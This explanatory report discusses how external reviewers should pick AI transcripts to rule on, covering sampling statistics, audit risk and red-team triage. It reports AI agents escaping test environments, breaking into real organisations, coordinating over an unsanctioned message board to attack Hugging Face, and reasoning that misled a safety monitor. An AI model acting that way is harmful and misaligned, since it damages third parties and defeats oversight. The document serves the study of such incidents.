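# Choosing which AI outputs an external reviewer should rule on

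## What an external reviewer does and why the choice of cases matters

External reviewers of AI outputs are people outside an AI company who judge whether particular outputs of its systems were acceptable. The reviewer may be a research nonprofit, an auditing firm or a standing board with its own charter. It can read only a tiny share of what a widely used system produces, and it can write out its reasons for even fewer cases. Its choice of cases therefore determines much of what it can learn and change.

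Meta's Oversight Board illustrates how few cases an external reviewer can rule on. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, launched the Board in 2019 to rule on disputed posts. In a little over five years, the Board published more than 200 decisions, or about forty a year, out of millions of requests, according to Engadget's *Meta isn’t setting its Oversight Board free just yet* (April 2026). A single decision can take months, while a popular chatbot can hold millions of conversations in a day.

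### One disputed answer

Suppose a tenant who has just moved out asks a chatbot to write a harsh online review that names the landlord and describes a broken boiler and an unreturned deposit. The chatbot declines, explaining that it avoids writing things that could harass a private individual, and offers a milder version without the name. The tenant objects that everything in the review would have been true, and files a complaint.

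The transcript is the record of that exchange, including both prompts and replies. For an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools, it also includes the tool use and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The policy is the set of written rules that the company wants the model to follow (here, a rule against harassing private individuals), together with the training and enforcement that apply them. The definition includes training and enforcement because a new written rule doesn't help the next tenant until the company also changes how the model behaves.

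A reviewer can handle the complaint with a short review or a ruling. In a short review, someone reads the transcript and records a label such as "wrongly refused", without publishing reasons. A ruling is a slower, reasoned decision on one transcript, meant to guide decisions on similar ones. To rule on the tenant's complaint, the reviewer would have to explain where truthful criticism of a named person ends and harassment begins, and whether it matters that the landlord is one man with a spare flat rather than a property company. If the reviewer recorded only a label, the next reader could decide the same question the other way.

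The pool is all the transcripts the reviewer could choose from. It might be everything the chatbot produced in a month, only the conversations users complained about, or only what the company agreed to hand over. A reviewer who mistakes one of these for another will draw bad conclusions even after reading the transcripts well. The docket is the small set of transcripts the reviewer picks from the pool for full rulings in a given period.

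### Measuring, correcting and settling the rule

A review can measure how often something goes wrong, correct individual errors, or settle what the rule should be. People who call for more oversight often want all three, which is reasonable, but the best transcript for one purpose can be useless for another.

Suppose a pool contains one million conversations from a single month. In one, a user converts a cake recipe from cups to grams and gets the right answer. In another, the chatbot tells a woman that her landlord has a year to return a deposit when the legal limit is thirty days, and she lets the matter drop. The tenant's refused review is also in the pool.

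For measurement, the recipe is as valuable as any other transcript, provided it was drawn at random. If the reviewer draws 400 transcripts at random and finds errors in 8, the estimated error rate is 2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 4 percent. That calculation depends on the 392 uneventful transcripts. The refused review cannot be included in the sample, because it reached the reviewer through a complaint, and nobody knows how many other users met a similar refusal and did not complain. If the reviewer read 400 complaints and found 240 of them justified, the error rate across the whole pool could still be a tenth of a percent or ten percent.

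If the purpose of review is to correct errors, the wrong deposit deadline is the most useful case to find. The answer was clearly wrong, a particular person lost money because of it, and the company could still tell her. The recipe has no error to correct. But a random draw finds only a small fraction of the errors. At a 2 percent error rate, the pool holds about 20,000 faulty conversations, and the draw included 8 of them.

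The refused review is the best of the three cases for settling the rule. Sensible people disagree about it, and the same question will arise about surgeons, former employers and local councillors as well as landlords, so one good answer could apply to all of those conversations. Despite the harm it did, the deposit error is a poor case for a ruling, because the rule against false legal information was already clear and the reviewer could conclude only that the chatbot should have got the number right.

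The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports a measurement of this sort for AI models. In July 2026 the Board's researchers sent ten models, from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, requests for politically critical material such as flyers and poems. The models refused 14 percent of the requests about countries with permissive speech laws and 34 percent of those about countries with restrictive laws. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users meet a refusal. An average also can't establish whether a particular refusal was wrong.

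The study did, however, raise the question of whether a model may apply one country's speech restrictions to a user in another. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the models often cited local law when they declined to answer, although the researchers sent the queries from Australia, where no such laws exist. This question is suited to a ruling because it is a matter of principle, which counting more refusals would not resolve.

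### Representative and emblematic selection

Representative selection means choosing cases that together reflect the pool, usually by random sampling. The reviewer sets each transcript's chance of selection (its inclusion probability) in advance, then draws at random. A random docket follows the frequencies in the pool, so a small one will often miss rare cases. If 3,000 of the pool's million conversations involve a refusal like the tenant's, a random docket of twenty has about a 6 percent chance of containing at least one.

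Emblematic selection means choosing a case because it presents an important question clearly, whether or not it is typical. The tenant's transcript would qualify if it used a real name, contained true statements, and involved only one rule. If the tenant had also asked for the landlord's home address, the case would have raised a question about privacy as well as the one about criticism, and the reviewer's reasons would be harder to apply to other conversations. Cases chosen this way can include a question that has come up only once, so readers cannot infer from the rulings how often anything happens.

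### Who reviews AI outputs in late 2026

Most outside review happens by invitation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how, until recently, evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that such tests miss dangers that arise while a company is still training a model or using it internally.

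In the autumn of 2026, companies began giving external evaluators more access. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, and Anthropic can still require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

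OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms at length. METR's part comes closest to choosing transcripts from a pool. It will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In this form of training, a model makes many attempts at tasks and receives rewards for good ones. METR may sample the records of those attempts, along with saved versions of the model and the logs of OpenAI's own monitoring. It sets its own priorities within the run, but the choice of run limits the pool before METR starts.

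Apollo will put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

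Others doubt that a reviewer invited by a company can check that company at all. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, is too close socially to Anthropic's staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The redaction terms give that objection some force, although a published report with visible gaps is still better than no report.

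The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) proposes four rules to fix the weakness: no payment that depends on findings, full editorial control for the evaluator, protection from retaliation, and access equal to that of a company's highly privileged employees. It allows an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This exception is a large one for anyone who wants to review ordinary conversations, because the tenant's complaint about the landlord may well fall under it.

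Embedded evaluators assess a model or the company's safeguards. They may read thousands of transcripts, but the terms of their work do not require them to decide whether the chatbot should have written the tenant's review, or require the company to follow such a decision.

Legislators have begun to require outside auditors as well. Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The requirement starts in 2028.

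Demand for outside scrutiny far exceeds supply and is badly coordinated. In *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, Pielemeier (2026) compared four open letters from July to October 2026. One had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, and another had 84 from academics, civil society groups and technical experts, mostly in the global majority. All four letters treat independent oversight as essential, but few people signed more than one, and their priorities differ. Two concentrate on third-party evaluation, the employees' letter asks the US government to gain time and strengthen oversight, and the fourth calls for a broad effort centred on human rights. Pielemeier directs an organisation that co-leads the project behind the fourth letter, which may have biased the comparison but is unlikely to have affected the signature counts.

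### The proposal for bodies that decide cases

In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026), Oversight Board members Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos propose that the leading AI companies set up independent bodies to decide particular cases and explain in public whether the company kept to its stated values. Yoshino is a professor of constitutional law at New York University, and Lemos is a Brazilian technology lawyer.

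They think legislation is necessary but slow, because by the time lawmakers have dealt with one generation of a technology, companies have moved to the next. A standing body can respond sooner, provided that its members are independent and representative, that the company cannot alter the standards for convenience, and that the body is open about its decisions and the company's replies. The standards could be the company's own prior commitments, such as the "constitution" that Anthropic has published for Claude, or they could come from international human rights law, on which the Board relies. The choice of standards matters in a case like the tenant's, where a refusal that fits a company's harassment rule might still look like an unjustified limit on free expression under human rights law.

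Yoshino and Lemos also list minimum conditions for an external review body. Its funding should be irrevocable. Its members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. The body needs a defined remit and a duty to act. It should separate binding decisions from advisory recommendations, and the company should respond publicly to both. They find that Anthropic's existing arrangements fall short of these conditions. The agreement governing the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold it to its mission, is not public, and the trustees serve one-year terms. Their Board colleague Suzanne Nossel has objected that the constitution has no enforcement mechanism.

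Yoshino and Lemos cite the Board's record as evidence that the model works. The Board has made more than 200 decisions that bound Meta and more than 300 recommendations, of which Meta adopted about 75 percent in whole or in part. These are the Board's own counts, and "in part" can include very different degrees of adoption. Yoshino and Lemos also sit on the kind of institution they are arguing for. This doesn't make them wrong, but the record shows only that a company can operate under binding decisions on posts, and their argument needs a broader claim.

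Yoshino and Lemos concede that content moderation differs from AI governance but hold that the principles for constraining private power carry over. One difference affects the choice of cases. When the Board overturns the removal of a post, the post goes back up, which gives its author a remedy. By the time anyone rules on the tenant's complaint, the conversation is over and the tenant has probably written the review without help. A ruling on an AI output can do little for the person who complained, so most of its value has to come from its effect on later conversations. This makes it more important to pick the right transcript, and Yoshino and Lemos do not say how the review bodies they propose should do so.

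### The Oversight Board's approach to AI companies

The Board would like to do some of this work. In December 2025, Paolo Carozza, now its co-chair, told Engadget about "really preliminary" conversations with other technology companies about generative AI (*Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026*). In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) then announced plans to press for safeguards in the design of language models and to engage more companies.

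The Board could take on AI companies only if Meta agreed to change the Board's governing legal documents. Talks about this began in the autumn of 2025. By April 2026 some AI companies had privately signalled that they were open to working with the Board, a source told Engadget, but Meta had not said whether it would make the changes. Board members have received confidential briefings on Meta's moderation systems for years, and the prospective clients are Meta's competitors.

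The Board's long-term funding is also uncertain. Tech Brew's *Meta may cut the cord on its “supreme court”* (2026), relaying reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says that Meta told Board members it might stop funding them after 2028, and that the two sides were discussing a full split in which the Board would serve other platforms and find its own income. In May Meta committed additional funds to support the Board through 2028. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, notes that the question of AI companies remained open.

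The Board has meanwhile done work that needs nobody's permission. Its July study of ten models was its first research on a subject not directly related to social media moderation, and Engadget pointed out that the Board has no formal means of influencing the companies whose models it tested. On October 1 the Board published an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The same day it announced research on how platforms should use language models in moderation, in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). All of this is guidance, and no AI company has publicly agreed to let the Board decide cases.

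Courts can rule on a company's liability for an AI output when somebody sues. As of early December 2026, no other body is known to issue binding rulings on individual AI outputs. The nearest thing is the Board's work for Meta, which has included cases about deepfakes and other manipulated media. Those rulings bind Meta, but they concern whether a post may stay on a platform, not whether a model should have produced the image.

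## Gathering candidates and sorting red-team reports

Before a reviewer can choose cases, somebody has to find transcripts worth considering. These can come from users who appeal, the company, automated monitors, staff, random draws, and red-teamers, who attack a model to expose its faults. Whoever controls a source influences which transcripts it supplies.

### Who controls each source

The company decides how easy it is to complain, but an appeal starts only when a user notices a problem and cares enough to report it. The tenant knew that the chatbot had refused to write the review, but the woman who was given the wrong deposit deadline believed the answer, so she had no reason to complain.

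Appeals also miss people harmed by an output who never used the system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Claude models were supposed to attack fictional targets in a sealed environment, but some had reached the internet and broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the break-in.

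Company referrals may be the best-informed candidates a reviewer gets, since the company can search its whole pool and knows which cases its staff argue about. But the company can also withhold an awkward case. In August 2026, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked OpenAI for the logs of several security incidents. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not released them and had instead pointed to its own presentation and blog post and to outside assessments.

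Automated monitors can read far more than people can. But the company normally writes them, so they look for failures its engineers have already imagined. They can also misjudge what they read. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the break-in that most worried the company, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent.

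Red-teamers find failures that ordinary users might take years to encounter. The sponsor chooses the model, the targets and the prizes, and the testers choose the attacks. Red-team reports rarely include common, mundane errors, such as a chatbot giving a wrong deadline in answer to a polite question, because those errors don't win prizes.

Employees know about cases that no search term would catch. They decide whether to speak, but their employer can limit what they share or what the reviewer publishes. Anthropic has agreed that its employees may share confidential information with METR during METR's investigation of the break-ins, whereas OpenAI limits what Apollo may publish from its talks with staff. Employees also don't report what they have come to regard as normal.

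Random draws give the reviewer control, if the company hasn't trimmed the pool beforehand. They show how common an ordinary failure is but are nearly useless for finding rare failures. Anthropic eventually counted seven test runs with break-ins in a search of about 481 million transcripts. A random draw of 10,000 from that pool would have had about a one in 7,000 chance of including any of them. Most reviewers will therefore want flagged transcripts as well as random ones, and will have to weight the two differently before calculating any rate.

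### Why appeals are not a sample of errors

Court records have the same problem. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), George Priest and Benjamin Klein concluded that the disputes that reach a judgment are a poor guide to disputes in general, because the parties settle most disputes and the ones they settle aren't a random sample.

In their model, a plaintiff claims a sum J. The plaintiff puts the chance of winning at P_p, and the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at P_d. A trial would cost the two sides C in total, and a settlement would cost them S. The plaintiff will accept any offer that beats the expected award minus the extra cost of a trial. The defendant will pay anything up to the expected award plus the extra cost of a trial. No sum satisfies both of them if

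P_p − P_d > (C − S) / J

For a $100,000 claim with trial costs of $30,000 and settlement costs of $10,000, the right-hand side is 0.2. If both sides agree on the plaintiff's chance of winning, they settle, for a large sum if that chance is 90 percent and a small one if it is 10 percent. They go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's, say 65 percent against 40.

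A gap that wide is most likely when the facts lie close to the legal standard, where a small difference in reading the evidence changes the predicted winner. Priest and Klein showed that if both sides have equal stakes, the plaintiffs' share of trial victories approaches 50 percent as the parties' predictions become more accurate, wherever the legal standard lies. If courts made negligence much harder to prove, the parties would settle on new terms and plaintiffs would still win about half of the trials.

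Unequal stakes change the result. A hospital that fears for its reputation will settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones it expects to win, so plaintiffs will win fewer than half of the trials. Steven Shavell, in *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible* (1996), showed that when one side has private information, plaintiffs can win any share of trials. This makes the 50 percent prediction less reliable and gives more reason not to infer error rates from judgments.

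An AI company, like a defendant, can affect which cases reach an external reviewer. If it corrects obvious errors as soon as users complain, and users with hopeless complaints give up, the reviewer will see mostly doubtful cases. The reviewer might then overturn half of the appeals in both January and June, even if the company's error rate had halved or doubled in between. A company that feared a ruling on criticism of private individuals could also write the tenant's review and close the complaint, which would keep the question from reaching the reviewer.

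The comparison with litigation is imperfect because Priest and Klein's parties know that they have a dispute and can estimate its monetary value. Many chatbot users don't know that an answer was wrong, and few would spend an evening appealing against one that was merely bad. Many complaints are therefore lost before any bargaining starts, and those about clear errors are lost as readily as those about close calls. So a reviewer can't assume that appeals cluster around the hard questions, though appeals that survive a company's own review are a sensible place to look for them.

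### Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts

The break-ins at the three organisations happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error made it available. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about it.

Anthropic began looking on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment, and identified the three incidents the next day. To move quickly, it had used AI agents to search for the relevant runs, but their search never covered one batch that had also had internet access. Anthropic came across that batch in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it, from January. Preparing for outside review therefore exposed a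 gap in the pool that the July search had left.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including evaluations unrelated to security and records from reinforcement learning. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

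That is somewhat reassuring about break-ins, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of a search. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen, and Anthropic designed this one knowing what the four looked like. The search also covered only one kind of failure, so the 472 million transcripts that the initial scan passed over could contain many wrong answers and unjustified refusals. The severity threshold is also better for finding emergencies than for finding cases to rule on, since a mild incident may present a question more clearly than a serious one.

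Anthropic searched its own records, mainly using its own model to read them. METR's investigation may provide an outside check. The agreement gives METR eight weeks, which the two organizations can extend, and access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

### The transcripts that OpenAI gave to METR and Redwood

OpenAI had a larger incident in July 2026, when agents it was testing on hacking tasks found a way to exchange messages, although it had meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra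 and Greenblatt, 2026), describes in unusual detail how they got their evidence.

The team was to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. When they arrived at the end of July, they received about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the board's full record of some 1.2 million entries, mostly fragments of files. The full record arrived late on the last day. The team submitted a draft that warned of large gaps, and OpenAI invited them back.

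On the second visit, in early August, the team asked how OpenAI had picked the transcripts, which now numbered about 285. OpenAI had searched for signs of the steps in the intrusion, which is a reasonable way to find the attack but can easily miss the activity around it. The team's analysis suggested that the set held only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI repeated the analysis and estimated the share at roughly 30 percent.

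For the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a simpler method, along the lines the team had proposed. It searched for the message board's address and handed over all 1,196 matching transcripts from the main week of the incident. Together with the earlier set, this made about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

The team then checked the new set for completeness. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and had AI agents search the transcripts for each one's author. The agents traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them, matched another six to a likely author, and could not explain one. With one miss in 100, true coverage could be anywhere from about 95 percent to nearly 100. Many transcripts lacked short stretches of activity, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90 percent of the agent activity on the board. Any reviewer who receives a pool from a company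 could run the same test if there is a second record to sample from.

Some of the investigation's omissions came from its terms. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only. The formal period began on June 26, but virtually all of the data came from those seven days. The investigation did not cover agents' use of unsanctioned boards in training since May, or their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. It also did not examine whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern or how it had arisen in training.

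The text search found agents that had used the message board, so the set also contains almost nothing about the rest of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. More than 90 percent of the agents active on the board at the height of the attack quickly joined in. Nobody can tell from these transcripts how an agent would have behaved if it had never found the board.

AI agents did most of the reading, because people could not have done it in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take one person more than thirty working years to read. The team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to search for specified behaviours and summarise what it found, then spot-checked the results by hand.

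Wijk and colleagues reported that the analysis agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its conduct look better than it was. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, making up about 5 percent of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis but were not confident that they would have noticed. If a reviewer lets an AI system draw up the list of candidates, it is sensible for people to read every finalist in full and some of the transcripts that the system rejected.

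### What critics said of the terms

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, although the team states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text notes. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in free computing credits. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

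According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had earlier said that such an investigation should include complete transcripts, staff interviews, the ability to run the models involved, and searches of the training data. METR also wanted companies to log incidents systematically, so that the worst would routinely reach independent researchers. At OpenAI, the team got transcripts and interviews but could not run the model responsible for about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers.

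Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such limits. Khlaaf points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though their makers also care about intellectual property, in a passage quoted in AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI drew on the METR report to argue for a federal agency that would investigate AI companies.

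The critics are right that the investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. If OpenAI had kept to the two-day plan, the published findings would have been based on transcripts containing less than a third of the relevant activity. OpenAI went well beyond the plan, and the final data were good enough for the team to measure what was missing.

Later access has not always produced a fuller public record. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Such a restriction would be worse for a reviewer who issues rulings than for one who estimates risk, because a ruling has to include the facts it applies to.

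### Checking that a transcript is authentic

Wijk and colleagues also found that some of the records they received had been altered. A reviewer therefore has to check that a transcript is authentic before selecting it. A ruling based on a false record will misdirect every later decision that relies on the ruling, and withdrawing it may not undo the training that followed.

Most problems will be more mundane, such as a cropped screenshot that leaves out the message in which the user told the chatbot to be rude. The reviewer should ask the company for the whole conversation, including any system instructions the user couldn't see, and compare it with the user's copy.

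The best check on an AI agent's transcript is a second record, kept by a system that the agent could not change. If the transcript shows that the agent sent an email, the mail server should have a matching entry. A company can also compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each transcript when the conversation ends. This is a short string that no longer matches the file if anyone edits it later, but it doesn't reveal errors in the original logging.

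Gaps in transcripts also need attention. The transcripts OpenAI supplied lacked times for individual actions. Many were missing short stretches, partly because the agents' software environments had reset, and an unknown share appeared to break off early. A case should wait if the missing part could change the ruling; otherwise, the reviewer can accept the incomplete transcript.

Researchers sometimes edit transcripts for good reasons. For example, Anthropic changed the evidence in copies of its incident transcripts to test whether the models would act differently. Such copies need clear labels, or one may end up in the candidate pool as a record of a real event.

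### Triage of red-team reports

Red-teaming can produce far more reports than a reviewer can read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings. Participants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 of them (about 3 percent) succeeded. A reviewer with a docket of twenty would have to discard nearly all of the successful attacks too.

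Triage starts with reproducing the reported output. The reviewer, or a trusted tester, should run the same prompts several times on the same version of the model, because outputs vary from run to run, and record a count, such as 7 successes in 20. In one case, an Anthropic model stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real, which looked like good judgment. But when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same transcript, the model carried on attacking in most of the reruns. A report that nobody can reproduce may still be true, since the company may have changed the model in the meantime.

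The next step is to merge duplicates, grouping reports by cause rather than wording. Anthropic's seven runs became four incidents because four of the runs were attempts at the same exercise and attacked the same company. In the competition, attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others, so the 60,000 successes contained far fewer distinct weaknesses. The number of reports merged into each group is worth keeping as a rough sign of how easy the fault is to find. Reports that look alike can still differ in substance. A refusal to criticise a mayor may look the same as a refusal to criticise a landlord, but only the mayor holds public office.

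Severity (how bad one instance is) and reach (how many people the same fault could affect) need separate ratings. Severity has two parts, the harm done and the model's conduct. In July, Anthropic identified the most serious impact as a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. In its later assessment, Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model had continued despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet.

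The reviewer then has to separate known bugs from open policy questions. A useful test is whether two informed people who had read the policy would agree that the output was wrong. If they would, the company has a bug to fix and a ruling would add little. The faulty internet connection was a bug, but the conduct of Opus 4.7 raises a policy question. Its reasoning shows that it recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. The prompt set no limits on where it could look. A ruling could settle, for many other tasks, whether an agent may treat the absence of stated limits as permission.

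Reports can be sorted wrongly at this point, so it should be possible to re-sort them later. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, partly because the models had written that they were in a simulation. After more thorough tests, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on those statements and that the models' behaviour was misaligned. A reviewer who had filed the incidents under configuration errors in July would have missed the more important question of whether the models had behaved in a misaligned way.

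The rules of a bug bounty described in *To Err is AI* (McGregor et al., 2024) included part of this distinction. In August 2024, 495 people tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To be paid, they had to show that the model's public documentation needed to change, and a single bad output was not enough. A panel from the developer's side decided whether they had met this condition. An external reviewer could similarly require anyone who nominates a transcript to state which rule is unclear or missing.

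The answers determine where each report goes. Bugs go to the company's engineers, and a short review later confirms the repair. Anything that could cause serious harm goes to the security team at once, because a ruling may take months. If an earlier ruling already covers the point, staff apply it. Open questions are added to the list of candidates for the docket, with the reproduction count and the number of merged reports.

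Software security teams use comparable schemes, such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed and the US cybersecurity agency CISA adapted. An analyst using SSVC works through a decision tree, whereas many other schemes give each flaw a score. In CISA's version, the analyst judges whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control it would give, and how far essential services and public well-being depend on the affected system. These judgments lead to one of four decisions (Track, Track*, Attend or Act), which set how quickly to respond.

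A tree of this kind would suit the bugs among red-team reports. Analysts who reach different decisions can see which answer they disagreed on, which is hard with a single score. But SSVC measures urgency and treats every vulnerability as a fault. The tenant's refused review would be rated Track, the lowest category, because it involves no attacker and no danger to the public. Reviewers should therefore separate out the policy questions before ranking anything by urgency.

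## Combining random samples with risk-based selection

Triage deals with failures that somebody has already noticed. To learn how many others the pool contains, a reviewer has to read transcripts that nobody flagged, most of which will be uneventful. Auditors and tax authorities face the same problem, and they usually examine some records that look risky and others chosen at random. A reviewer can combine risk-based and random selections into one valid estimate only if each transcript's probability of being selected is set before the draw.

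### What a random sample can rule out

In a simple random sample, every transcript is equally likely to be selected, so the company can't steer the reviewer towards flattering cases and the reviewer's hunches can't distort the result. Precision depends on how many transcripts the reviewer reads and hardly at all on the size of the pool, so 600 transcripts from a pool of one million are about as informative as 600 from a hundred million.

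Suppose the reviewer reads 600 random transcripts and finds no violations. The true rate could still be above zero, and a calculation known as the rule of three gives a limit. If a share p of the pool violates the policy, the chance of drawing n transcripts without a single violation is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. With n = 600, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.5 percent. A pool of one million could still contain almost 5,000 violations.

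The upper bound on the failure rate falls slowly as the sample grows. To get it down to one in 10,000, the reviewer would have to read 30,000 transcripts and find no failures. No random sample of practical size could put a useful bound on the rate of a failure as rare as Anthropic's break-ins.

The rule also assumes that readers recognise every violation. If they miss half, the bound for 600 clean transcripts doubles to 1 percent. A reader who didn't know the legal deadline for returning a deposit would have passed the wrong answer about it.

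A small group within the pool may need its own sample. If 5 percent of conversations concern housing law, a random draw of 600 will include about 30 of them. Even if the reviewer finds no errors in those 30, the error rate for housing questions could still be as high as about 10 percent. In stratified sampling, the reviewer divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 housing conversations would lower that upper bound to about 1 percent, but the reviewer would have to read fewer conversations from other groups.

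### How auditors decide where to look

Financial auditors can't check every transaction in a company's books, so they concentrate on the accounts most likely to be wrong. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for the auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Its standard *AS 1101* requires auditors to reduce audit risk to an appropriately low level. Audit risk is the chance of approving accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning one large enough to matter to investors.

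The standard divides audit risk into parts. Inherent risk is the chance that an account is misstated before anyone considers the company's own checks. Control risk is the chance that those checks fail to prevent or catch the misstatement. Detection risk, in the 2010 text of the standard reproduced by Justia (2010), is the chance that the auditor's procedures miss a misstatement that exists and could be material. TSCPA's *Enhanced Auditor Guidance for Identifying and Assessing the Risk of Material Misstatement* describes the risk that the accounts are wrong as the product of the first two. Textbooks usually write the whole model as a multiplication:

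audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Suppose an auditor puts the inherent risk of an inventory account at 80 percent and the control risk at 50 percent, and wants an audit risk of no more than 5 percent. Multiplying the first two gives 40 percent, so the auditor's tests may miss at most one misstatement in eight. If the company's checks failed only a tenth of the time, much lighter tests would do. The auditor can assess the first two risks but can't change them, so the only way to manage the total is through the amount and quality of testing. In practice many auditors use grades such as "high" and "low" because nobody knows the percentages.

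The model carries over to transcripts fairly well. Questions about tenancy law have a higher inherent risk than recipe conversions. Control risk depends on the company's filters and monitors. Detection risk depends on who reads the transcripts, and a housing lawyer may reduce it more than three extra generalists would. But the product of the three risks is only as accurate as the guesses behind it. An assessor who relied on the monitor that overlooked most of Anthropic's worst break-in would have rated control risk far too low.

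Auditors also use monetary unit sampling, which gives large items a better chance of selection. The auditor treats every dollar in an account as a unit, picks dollars at a regular interval from a random starting point, and selects the whole invoice that contains each one. For an account of $1,000,000 and 50 picks, the interval is $20,000. A $5,000 invoice has a 25 percent chance of selection, while a $40,000 invoice is certain to be selected.

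In *Counting Under Disagreement*, Koomullil (2026) applied a similar idea to text, estimating how much of $126.4 billion in grants to US colleges and universities was for research. Tax filings described the grants in 121,070 distinct phrases. The single word "Education" covered 45,082 grants worth $13.9 billion, so mislabelling it would have mattered far more than mislabelling a phrase that appeared once. Koomullil therefore drew the sample for human reading largely in proportion to dollars.

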